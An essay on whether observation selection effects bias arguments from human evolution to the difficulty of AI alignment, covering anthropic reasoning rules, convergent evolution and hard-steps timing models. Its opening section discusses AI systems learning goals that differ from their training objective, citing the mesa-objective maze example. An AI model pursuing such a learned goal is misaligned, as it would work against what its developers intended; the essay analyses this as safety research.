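# Observation selection effects in arguments from evolution to the difficulty of AI alignment

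## What is inferred from evolution about aligning AI, and what could bias it?

AI alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and the goals its makers intended. Developers train a modern AI system until it performs well rather than writing its goals by hand, so it ends up with whatever goals the training produced. It is hard to know in advance how often such a process will produce the intended goals. People have therefore looked to human evolution as an earlier case, because natural selection is the only process, apart from AI research itself, known to have produced minds that can reason about almost anything.

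Writers draw opposite lessons about AI alignment from human evolution. Some argue that humans never adopted the goal evolution selected for, and that AI developers should expect a similar failure. Others point to the eight billion humans alive, or to human kindness, and call the same history a success. The evidence for both views may be biased, because people can only study the history of a planet where evolution produced someone to study it. They may have been bound to observe some of the facts cited in these arguments, however difficult alignment is.

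### Selection and what it leaves behind

Training begins with an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers choose a measure of performance, usually a loss function, which gives a high number for bad outputs and a low number for good ones. An algorithm calculates how a small change to each value would affect the loss, adjusts all the values slightly to lower it, and repeats the process on new examples. After enough rounds, the network performs well on the chosen measure.

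Natural selection has a similar outline, though it has no designer. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, gives an example with peppered moths. If 1% of a moth's offspring survive to breeding age and a surviving moth has 300 offspring on average, its fitness, in the simplest sense, is three. In a soot-blackened city, a gene variant for dark wings might raise survival to 1.33% and fitness to four. If the two variants start out equally common, this small edge is enough for the fitter one to make up almost 90% of the population seven generations later. Animals can also spread their genes by helping their kin, who share many of them. An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is its success in passing on its genes,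 including the copies that its relatives carry.

Training and evolution each have an outer objective, the measure by which the process selects. In training it is the loss, and in evolution it is reproductive success. Both processes can produce a mind with a learned goal, which is what the mind itself pursues and may differ from the outer objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls these the base objective and the mesa-objective, and illustrates the difference with a maze. An AI agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent may head for either one, and nothing in its training record shows which it will choose.

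Hubinger and colleagues also separate two places where an AI project can go wrong. The outer objective may poorly capture what the developers wanted, or the learned goal may differ from the outer objective. Evolution can illustrate only the second problem, because there was no intention behind natural selection, and the paper uses it that way. Plants mostly rely on fixed responses tuned by selection, while humans plan. Few humans plan with the frequency of their genes in mind, and some decide to have no children. The paper offers this as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. It warns in a footnote that the comparison will not hold up under close scrutiny, but others have relied on it much more heavily.

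### Three arguments from one history

The argument from failure has two premises: natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, and the resulting minds do not pursue it, as the use of contraception shows. The conclusion is that an AI trained on some objective will probably end up pursuing something else. Sotala states the argument in nearly this form in order to attack it. The best-known recent version is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' summary of the book gives the argument under the heading "You Don't Get What You Train For".

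The argument from success starts from the premise that evolution had an objective, roughly the copying of genes, and that humans have spread enormously by that measure. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, puts them above a typical species of great ape by a factor of more than ten thousand. On this argument, evolution kept intelligent minds in line with its objective, so AI developers can hope to do the same.

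The argument from approval sets aside what natural selection optimised for. It holds that natural selection was not directed at making its products kind or fair, yet produced creatures whose values we think good, so optimising processes tend to produce good values and AI training may well do so too. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a related but more careful argument, that evolution gave humans a moral sense because small groups of clever primates with demanding children needed to cooperate. "Natural alignment" of AI is then possible if the evolution of AI turns out to be relevantly similar to ours, a condition on which much of the argument depends. The paper adds that certain norms may be stable strategies for any sufficiently intelligent social being, in which case AI could arrive at them independently. Nate Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, considers the related idea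 that the pressures which made humans nice and honest will also act on AI, and dismisses it as wishful thinking about where niceness comes from.

One can also argue from the contrast between evolution and AI development. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that natural selection produces selfishness and a taste for dominance, whereas developers and users select AI for usefulness, so the danger is flattery rather than conquest. This may be right, but it relies on inferring the learned goal from the outer objective, which is unsafe if the argument from failure is correct.

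### What the arguments measure

The premises of the three arguments could all be true. Individual people mostly do not aim at genetic fitness, there are a great many people, and people generally approve of human values. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these as competing answers to the same question.

The arguments from failure and from success both depend on whether the result of evolution matches its objective, but the first is based on what people are trying to do and the second on how many people there are. Cannell and the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre spent much of a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), debating whether to compare evolution's objective with the individual or the species. Cannell pointed out that in many species most individuals never reproduce, so individual shortfalls are to be expected. TekhneMakre replied that many humans obviously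 could have more children if they tried, but they aren't trying.

Writers disagree about whether evolution has an objective to match. Sotala argues that evolution selects for different traits at different times, and that fitness only measures how strongly it is selecting at the time. Dark moths, for example, did better while cities were sooty, and light moths did better once the air cleared. During the dialogue, TekhneMakre came to accept that evolution has no utility function, meaning no fixed ranking of outcomes that it works to satisfy. This left a looser version of the argument from failure, in which a process selected very hard for one thing and the resulting mind pursued another. That version seems to be enough to give the analogy some force, but it makes the size of the "failure" difficult to state.

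In the argument from approval, the test is whether the result is good by our own values, not whether it matches evolution's objective. People who cared only about their inclusive genetic fitness would match that objective perfectly, but most of us would find them appalling. Soares illustrates this with an offer in which you die now and are replaced by something that uses your atoms to spread your genes as efficiently as possible. Hardly anyone would accept. In the argument from failure, the love of art and the affection for friends that make human values look good to us are part of the evidence that something went wrong. Soares therefore asks for two claims to be kept separate. The first is that humans do not optimise for genetic fitness. The second, which needs its own defence, is that a future would be poor if AI cared about goodness only in the way we care about our genes.

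For AI developers, the two measures agree more closely. If the developers intend something good and their outer objective captures it, a system that matches the objective is also good by their own standards. Evolution had no one in the developers' position, which is why people can read the same history both as a warning and as reassurance.

### The net and the planet

Suppose you catch a hundred fish to find out how small the fish in a pond get, and every one is more than six inches long. If the holes in your net let anything smaller escape, the catch is no evidence about whether the pond has smaller fish. Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening of a 2002 book on the subject, begins with this example, which comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. The measurements are accurate, but concluding that the pond has no small fish wrongly assumes that the net took fish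 of every size. Darren Bradley's *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* also uses the net to show that a sample means little until one knows the method that produced it.

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because some facts had to hold for anyone to be there to observe them. Bostrom distinguishes it from other selection effects with a story from Francis Bacon, in which a man in a temple is shown a picture of people who made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck. He asks where they have painted the ones who drowned after their vows. Leaving out the drowned is a selection effect, but not an observation selection effect, since anyone on shore could have noticed that some sailors were missing.

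The fact that intelligent life arose on Earth does not show that it arises on most planets like Earth. However few such planets produce intelligence, anyone who considers the question will trace their origin to one that did. Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey that asks every civilisation in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. All of them would answer yes, whether intelligence were common or extremely rare. You could use their answers to estimate how common it is only if you also learned how many civilisations replied and how many planets there are.

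Well before the present debate, several writers overlooked this selection effect when they argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that observers will find intelligence on their own planet however hard it is to evolve, and then looked for other evidence that might still support the argument.

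### How much a fact is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The odds you should give the hypotheses after seeing the evidence are the odds you gave them before, multiplied by this ratio.

In the pond example, you start out thinking it equally likely that every fish is over six inches and that half of them are under. You catch five, all big. With a net that catches every size equally well, this result was certain on the first hypothesis and had a probability of (1/2)^5, or 1/32, on the second. The likelihood ratio is 32, so you should now be about 97% confident that the pond has no small fish. With the net that lets every small fish escape, all five were certain to be big on either hypothesis. The ratio is then 1, as it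 is for any evidence that is certain under both hypotheses, and the odds don't change.

Selection can also remove most of the evidence without removing all of it. Suppose the net holds small fish a tenth as well as big ones. Each fish you land from the mixed pond is then big with probability 10/11, and five big ones in a row have a probability of about 0.62. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which raises your credence that the pond has only big fish from 50% to roughly 62%.

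The same comparison can be made with planets instead of fish. On one hypothesis, intelligence arises on half of all Earth-like planets; on a second, it arises on one in a billion. Finding intelligence on a planet picked at random from a catalogue would favour the first hypothesis by 500 million to one. But if there are a trillion Earth-like planets, even the second hypothesis implies about a thousand inhabited ones, and the inhabitants of each will find that their own planet produced intelligence. On Bostrom's reading, finding intelligence on the planet where we evolved therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, provided that intelligence is likely to arise somewhere on both hypotheses. If only a thousand Earth-like planets existed, the odds on the second hypothesis would be about a million to one against there being any observers, and our existence would count heavily against it.

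Some philosophers reject this treatment because they think the fact to be explained is that intelligence arose on this planet in particular, which is more probable if intelligence evolves easily. Two rival rules for reasoning from one's own existence, the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption, also differ on whether that existence favours hypotheses with more observers.

Another worry is that appeals to selection effects can explain away too much. Suppose a prisoner facing a firing squad hears the shots and finds himself alive. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (Weisberg, 2005) argues that Elliott Sober's view of selection effects would forbid plainly correct inferences in everyday cases, and attributes the mistake to confusion over what counts as background knowledge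 when comparing likelihoods. Bostrom's condition suggests how the prisoner's case differs from the evolution of intelligence on Earth. If the marksmen had aimed to kill, there would very probably be no survivor to consider the question, whereas a large enough universe would contain observers even if intelligence were rare.

When someone carries a fact over from evolution to AI, we should therefore ask whether an observer would have seen it whichever hypothesis was true. That depends on both whether an observer would exist and what that observer would find, so asking only whether we could have observed anything else is not enough.

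## Does our existence show that intelligence is easy to evolve?

Decades before the current debate about AI's goals, people cited evolution as evidence that AI was feasible. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1976 that birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before humans mastered it, and that intelligent animals should give us the same confidence about thinking machines. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that we can probably produce human-level AI before long, because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, we probably can too.

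Shulman and Bostrom raised the selection effect against this argument. The argument is about what AI can do, not about alignment, but they worked out in detail how much of it still holds given the objection.

Shulman and Bostrom break Chalmers's reasoning into three steps. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it was "non-hard" for evolution. If it was non-hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before too long. Shulman and Bostrom grant the last step. The second step needs some independent reason to think that engineers are good at finding solutions, and anyone confident enough in engineers' abilities would not need the evolutionary argument.

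In another version, the engineers rerun evolution inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as mutations that always kill, but this might reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or by twenty-five. The estimate also covers only one planet. If only a tiny fraction of planets with life produce intelligence, the engineers would have to simulate a huge number of them to be reasonably sure of success.

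Both versions therefore need the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom test it by comparing two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, brains can improve by small steps from the most primitive nervous systems to ours, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, no series of small improvements leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so under Hard Intelligence the universe would almost certainly contain no observers unless it were vastly larger than the part we can see.

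If the cosmos is that large, civilisations will exist in both scenarios. The two leading rules for reasoning from one's own existence disagree about what those civilisations should conclude.

### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the rules with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You are in one of the rooms, and you know all this. How likely is it that the coin landed heads? How likely is it once you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10?

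The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the actual observers in your reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as drawn. If the class here is everyone in the rooms, then before you know your number, your situation is the same as everyone else's whichever way the coin fell, so you have learned nothing and your credence in heads stays at 1/2. Then you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, which was certain on heads but had a probability of only 10/1000, or 1/100, on tails. The likelihood ratio is 100, so your credence in heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

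Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. To apply it, you multiply the ordinary probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it whose situation is indistinguishable from yours, then rescale so that the results add up to one. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether there are ten people (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room. Before you know your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, so your credence in heads is 1/101. Once you learn that your room is among the first ten, there are ten people in your position on either outcome, and your credence in heads goes back up to 1/2.

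Under both SSA and SIA, learning the room number multiplies the odds on heads by a hundred. The two rules differ on the odds you should assign before learning it, because finding that you exist leaves the odds even under SSA but is strong evidence for tails under SIA.

### From rooms to planets

Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve depends on which anthropic assumption we use. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member of the class comes from a planet that produced intelligence, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so the mere fact that we evolved doesn't support the claim that it is easy.

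Under SIA, the same fact is overwhelming evidence for Non-hard Intelligence, which implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. If you began by thinking the two scenarios equally likely, you should now favour Non-hard Intelligence by 10^1000 to one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if the rest of the evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, a believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

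SIA counts only observers who have our evidence, which limits how easy it can make intelligence look. Our planet took about 4.5 billion years to produce us, and we see no sign of other civilisations. If intelligence arose quickly and almost everywhere, fewer civilisations would have a history like ours, and an earlier one might have settled Earth before humans could evolve. SIA therefore tends to favour hypotheses on which intelligence evolves fairly reliably over billions of years and something later, such as the impossibility of interstellar travel, prevents us from seeing other civilisations. The possibility that we live in a computer simulation complicates the calculation, but Shulman and Bostrom find that SIA still gives Hard Intelligence a negligible probability.

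Critics worry that this result requires so little evidence. You can reach it without fossils or genetics, using only your own existence and some willingness to entertain the idea that intelligence is easy to evolve. In the slide talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman calls it "almost an a priori argument" that overwhelms most starting opinions almost regardless of the data.

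### Is existing like getting a phone call?

SIA is more plausible than this might suggest. Shulman's talk gives the example of a radio show that flips a coin, then calls one random number from the phone directory if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If the show calls you, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. SIA is right if existing is evidence in the same way that getting the call is.

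The Sleeping Beauty problem points to the same conclusion. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday. Experimenters will wake her on Monday and, if a fair coin lands tails, again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday, so she can't tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is? SIA-style reasoning gives 1/3, because heads leads to one waking and tails to two. Suppose that at each waking she can take a bet that wins her $2 if the coin landed tails and loses her $3 if it landed heads. If she gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, she will turn it down. But accepting every time would win her $4 on tails and lose her $3 on heads, an average gain of 50 cents per toss. The philosopher David Lewis defended 1/2, arguing that Beauty knew all along that she would wake and so has learned nothing. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using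 Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finds the arguments for 1/3 conclusive.

The best-known case against SIA is in Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Bostrom imagines that physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two equally well-supported candidates. One implies a trillion trillion observers in the cosmos, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a presumptuous philosopher, citing SIA, tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely. Under SIA, anyone who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers must also become certain of it. Bostrom thinks these are open scientific questions that nobody can settle just by noticing their own existence.

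Bostrom argues that existing is not like getting the phone call, because you would have noticed if your phone had stayed silent, but you could never have learned that you didn't exist. SIA would be correct if someone had first picked you from all the *possible* observers and then checked whether you were real. On Bostrom's view, your existence is evidence only against hypotheses on which your reference class would probably be empty.

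Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes a similar distinction with wolves. Suppose a forest has one pack, equally likely to be of five wolves or of ten, and I have promised to show you a wolf either way. You learn nothing about the size of the pack from seeing it. If instead both packs live in the forest and you glimpse a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to belong to the pack of ten. Burock's broader complaint is that these puzzles aren't special to observers. They also arise with coloured balls whenever nobody specifies how the sample was chosen, because the right answer depends on the sampling procedure. This seems correct, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between SSA and SIA, because we can't find out the procedure for our own existence as we could for wolves.

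### Bats and octopuses

Some facts about evolution are informative under either rule. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation, the ability of bats and dolphins to find their way by sound, exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Observers can exist without echolocating animals. If you reason as a random observer, you had a 1% chance of finding echolocation on your planet if it is rare, and were certain to find it if it is common. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that finding it makes the common hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the rare one. SIA gives the same ratio if the two hypotheses imply equally many observers, because a hundred times as many of them would share their planet with echolocating animals if echolocation is common.

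Sonar and intelligence both evolved on Earth within four billion years, so a naive engineer might suppose them comparably difficult. In his talk, Shulman calls this inference sensible for sonar but suspect for intelligence. By the same reasoning, it is also suspect for every trait in our ancestry that intelligence depends on. The origin of life, the first complex cells or the first nervous systems could have required an enormous amount of luck that we cannot see because of observation selection.

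Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same trait, is useful evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Observation selection guarantees that whatever intelligence requires evolved at least once, among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved again in another lineage.

Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago, and they use tools and seem to recognise themselves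 in mirrors.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lineage has a one-in-a-million chance of going from a worm to a tool user, and that a hundred lineages besides ours had the opportunity. However unlikely the step, we would find that our own ancestors had taken it. But the chance that any of the other hundred had would be only about one in ten thousand, so a single clever octopus would be strong evidence that the step is easier than that. Shulman and Bostrom treat the total probability of Hard Intelligence as the sum of the probabilities of all the particular ways in which intelligence might be hard to evolve, so the total falls whenever evidence from other animals rules one out.

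The ease with which octopus and crow intelligence evolved may be weak evidence about how easily human intelligence evolves. For example, octopus and crow brains may run on algorithms that can't be scaled up to anything like human thought, just as a chess program can beat grandmasters but is no use for anything else.

The lineages also inherited traits from a common ancestor. In Shulman and Bostrom's account, nervous systems evolved only once, before these lineages split, so the octopus offers no evidence about how hard it was to evolve the first neurons. The common ancestor may also have had less visible advantages. Eyes have evolved many times in very different forms, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure mechanism may have made large brains possible in all of these lineages,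 and evolving it may have taken extraordinary luck. The same goes for anything they all owe to the planet, such as its geology or its place in the Solar System.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this may not be evidence that the last stretch of evolution towards it was hard. Humans have driven many species to extinction, including, according to Shulman and Bostrom, all the other hominids, and now occupy the position of dominant tool user. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents a second from doing so, nearly every civilisation will find itself alone on its planet, whether the last stretch is easy or hard. Unlike most selection effects, which hide how difficult something was, this one could make the last stretch look harder than it was.

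Shulman's talk reduces the possibilities to three: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm, there may be a hard step between crows and people, or our distant ancestor may, by luck, have had a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend. Evidence from other animals doesn't settle which is true, but it makes it unlikely that the difficulty lies between the first nervous systems and the brains of crows and elephants. Shulman and Bostrom think this stretch is the most relevant to AI, because engineers already have computers and don't need to reinvent the cell. Shulman adds that none of the likelihood ratios are extreme under SSA, so your conclusion still depends a good deal on your prior. Shulman and Bostrom also use the timing of evolution as evidence about how many improbable steps there could have been.

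### Who belongs in the reference class?

The results under SSA assumed that we are random members of the class of evolved intelligent beings. Bostrom shows why the choice of reference class matters with a thought experiment in which a machine creates a black-bearded man in Room 1 and then, only if a fair coin lands heads, puts a second occupant in Room 2. You find that you are the man in Room 1. If the second occupant would have been a white-bearded man, you had a 1/2 chance of being in Room 1 on heads but were certain to be there on tails, so SSA lowers your credence in heads to 1/3. If it would have been a rock, your credence stays at 1/2, because you could not have been the rock. Bostrom leaves open what your credence should be if it would have been a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal.

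What SSA implies about the evolution of intelligence depends heavily on whether the reference class includes nonhuman animals such as chimpanzees. Suppose it includes every animal with any experience at all, and that planets with life have about equally many animals in both scenarios. Human-level minds are a small share of the class in Non-hard Intelligence, and their share is about 10^1000 times smaller in Hard Intelligence. Finding yourself to be one of them is therefore about 10^1000 times more probable if intelligence is easy to evolve. SSA was supposed to make our existence uninformative, but with this reference class it favors Non-hard Intelligence, as SIA does.

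A very narrow reference class, containing only observers whose experiences are indistinguishable from yours, causes the opposite problem. All of these observers know about bats and octopuses, however rare such animals are across the cosmos, so convergent evolution provides no evidence in a universe large enough to contain at least one such observer. Bostrom rejects the narrowest class because it would also prevent ordinary scientific observations from counting as evidence. In a big enough universe, some observer will misread an instrument in just the way needed to get our results, whatever the true laws are. We can learn from our measurements only if we can say that most observers are not so unlucky, so the class must include observers who see something different. Bostrom also rejects the widest class, which leads to other paradoxes, and accepts that reasonable people may disagree about the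 classes in between.

Neal finds this dependence on the reference class unacceptable. A prior probability at least expresses a belief about the world, but he argues that the choice of a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which should not change what we believe about how many planets have life.

### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal starts by observing that the choice of reference class doesn't matter if you accept both SSA and SIA. SIA multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by the number of observers in the class. SSA then multiplies it by the fraction of those observers who have your evidence. The size of the class cancels, leaving the number of observers with your evidence, which you can calculate without choosing a class.

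Neal's method, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, uses neither assumption. You take into account everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, and ask how probable each hypothesis makes it that *someone* with exactly those memories exists. Suppose any given observer has an extremely small chance ε of having them. With n observers, the probability that at least one does is very close to nε. A hypothesis with twice as many observers therefore makes it about twice as probable that someone has your memories, which matches the result of combining SSA and SIA.

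Neal also argues against using SSA alone by imagining two friends who share all their information. Suppose humans and members of another species pair off, one to one, as far as the numbers allow. Theory A implies ten humans and ten of the others, while Theory B implies ten humans and a hundred of the others. Everyone starts out thinking the theories equally likely, and each species uses only itself as its reference class. A human learns nothing from having a partner, because every human gets one on either theory. The partner was certain to be paired on Theory A but had only a one-in-ten chance on Theory B, and so favours Theory A by ten to one. The friends now disagree despite having the same information. If their reference class includes both species, they agree on odds of 5.5 to one for Theory A. If they add SIA, or use Neal's method, they agree on even odds. A defender of SSA can therefore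 avoid this disagreement only by knowing in advance everyone with whom they ought to agree.

Neal thinks the presumptuous philosopher example supports no clear conclusion about theories that differ in the size of the universe, but that the philosopher is right about theories that differ in how densely observers occur. Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ in density, so on his view our existence favours easy intelligence, though perhaps not by the full factor of 10^1000. The approximation nε holds only while a person with your exact memories is unlikely to exist. A universe large enough for Hard Intelligence to produce anyone may also be large enough to contain many copies of you if intelligence is easy, and further observers would then add little to the probability that at least one such person exists.

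In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) condition on all of a reasoner's memories, as Neal does, but reject that conclusion. In their example, Alice starts with no idea how common life is, so she spreads her credence evenly over the orders of magnitude of its frequency. Under Neal's method, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. They regard this as another case of the presumptuous philosopher problem.

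Their remedy, Full Indexical Conditioning, is to calculate the probability that Alice exists and that her set of memories is the one drawn from those of all observers. If there are M observers, the probability that she exists is about εM, and the probability of drawing her is 1/M. The product is ε however large M is, as long as there is at least one observer. Alice's existence therefore rules out only hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers. With a million suitable planets, for example, it counts against a chance of observers much below one in a million per planet and hardly distinguishes between higher values. The formula thus yields the condition that Bostrom had already attached to the selection effect.

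The second factor again requires a reference class, the group from which an observer is treated as drawn. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class makes no difference to substantive conclusions if the class is large enough. If Alice was born in Wales and wonders what share of people in the United Kingdom are Welsh, she can treat herself as drawn from the United Kingdom or from the whole world. Using the whole world adds a factor for the United Kingdom's share of the world's population, which is a separate question. However, the class must include everyone the question is about, and a class with only one member would reduce their method to Neal's.

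This works for Wales, but it is hard to see how it works for intelligence. We want to know what share of living planets produce intelligent observers, and the class that Brewer and colleagues use contains only conscious observers, so planets without any contribute nothing to the draw. If we add animals to the draw, as before, the total number of candidates hardly depends on how common intelligence is. The 1/M then no longer cancels the εM, and Alice's existence favours easy intelligence almost as strongly as it did under Neal's method. Brewer and colleagues say that changes to the class are unlikely to alter their result, but adding animals alters it by a factor of up to 10^1000.

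Whether our existence shows that intelligence is easy to evolve therefore still depends on an unsettled philosophical dispute. An argument from evolution that holds up whichever side is right needs to rest on facts that observers could easily have failed to find, such as those about echolocation and octopuses. Those facts at least count as evidence under SIA, under Neal's method, and under SSA with any reference class wide enough to let us learn from telescope observations.

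AI systems now carry out long programming projects and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, so Moravec and Chalmers were broadly right about what people could build. This doesn't show that they were right about evolution. Intelligence could be hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation, as Shulman says in his talk of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. AI engineers also had help that evolution lacked, since they trained their systems on the writing of a species that was already intelligent. Their success is evidence against the idea that workable algorithms for intelligence are extremely rare, but it has no bearing on how much luck it took for Earth to get living cells, or animals with neurons.

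## What does the timing of evolution on Earth say about improbable steps?

Comparisons between animals don't help us estimate the probability of steps that only our own ancestors took, or that came before the lineages split. For those steps, researchers have used timing instead. A planet stays habitable for a limited time, and any observers who evolve there must do so within it. How much of that time evolution used on Earth, and when the major transitions occurred, may be evidence of how much luck was involved.

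### Halfway through the life of the Sun

The argument goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter's paper *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Evolution had taken about four billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and the Sun would burn hydrogen steadily for about ten billion years, so we had appeared roughly halfway through its life. Carter found this surprising because the two processes are not directly related, since evolution is slow because living things are complicated, while stars last a long time because gravity is weak.

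Nobody can calculate from biology how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligent observers on a planet that stayed habitable forever. The answer might be a million years or a trillion trillion. Carter thought it unlikely in advance that this average would be close to the Sun's lifetime, since the two are unrelated. If it were far shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it were far longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before observers evolved. On the few exceptions, observers would have to evolve before the star failed but would be unlikely to evolve very early, so they would probably find, as we do, that much of the available time had gone. Carter concluded that evolution normally needs far more time than a planet has, and that civilisations like ours are exceedingly rare.

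Carter considered this rather strong evidence. Brewer and colleagues agree that it supports the same conclusion but call it weak. Its strength depends on how wide a range of times you consider plausible beforehand, and on the premise that the timescale of evolution is unrelated to that of the Sun, which some Earth scientists have since disputed.

### Five locks and one hour

Carter supposed that the path to intelligence includes some number of hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Easy steps are almost certain to happen, so a planet's chances depend on the hard ones. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson that illustrates how hard steps behave.

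Suppose someone has to pick five locks by trying combinations at random, without remembering which ones have failed. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. If you saw the times from one complete run, you could make a good guess at which time belonged to which lock. Now suppose everyone who tries has one hour for all five locks, and you hear only about the successes. In Hanson's sample success, the times are about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks still stand out, but the other three times are similar, even though the hardest of those locks is a hundred times harder than the easiest. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would average about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in successful runs.

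This happens because a lock that you are very unlikely to open within an hour is about equally likely to open at any moment in that hour. Making such a lock harder greatly reduces how many people succeed, but hardly changes when the successful ones open it.

If a hard step happens at a low constant rate λ, the chance that it happens within time t is about λt. If intelligence needs n such steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^n. Requiring a fixed order lowers this chance by a constant factor, but it still grows as t^n. With six hard steps, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely.

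Among planets that succeed before habitability ends at time T, the share that finished by an earlier time t is (t/T)^n. The rates cancel out of this formula, which is why successful histories contain so little information about how hard the steps were. On average, the last step comes at nT/(n+1). The time left after it and the gaps between hard steps each average T/(n+1). Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, allow for easy steps by subtracting the time those take before applying the result. In the lock example, the easy locks take about 0.09 hours, so the three hard locks and the time left at the end should average about 0.23 hours each.

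Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and each would take far longer than a lifetime to appear in any particular cell. About 40% of people develop cancer anyway, because each of us has some 30 trillion cells. Data on when cancers develop confirm the power law. Doctors can observe the people who stay healthy, but with planets we have one success and no failures to compare it with.

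### Counting the steps

The formula for leftover time gives a quick estimate of n. In 1983 Carter thought that about half of the Sun's ten billion years remained, which implies a single hard step, and he allowed at most two. This surprised him because the fossil record seems to show a long series of advances, such as the placenta, which would suggest several tens of hard steps. He saw two possible explanations. Earth might become uninhabitable long before the Sun burns out, or most of the apparent advances, however improbable, might not have been necessary for a civilisation, which could perhaps have arisen among animals that lay eggs.

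Later climate models supported a shorter future for complex life on Earth, which may have only about another billion years because the Sun is growing brighter. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, therefore raised the estimated number of improbable steps to between four and eight. His six candidates were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation.

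The estimated number of hard steps depends on how much longer Earth is expected to stay habitable. If 1.1 billion years remain out of 5.6 billion, the formula gives about four. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues for a longer future, perhaps 1.8 billion years, which would lower the estimate to two or three. Hanson and colleagues also apply the formula to the roughly 0.4 billion years before life appeared. That gives around twelve steps, and they settle on a middle estimate of at least six.

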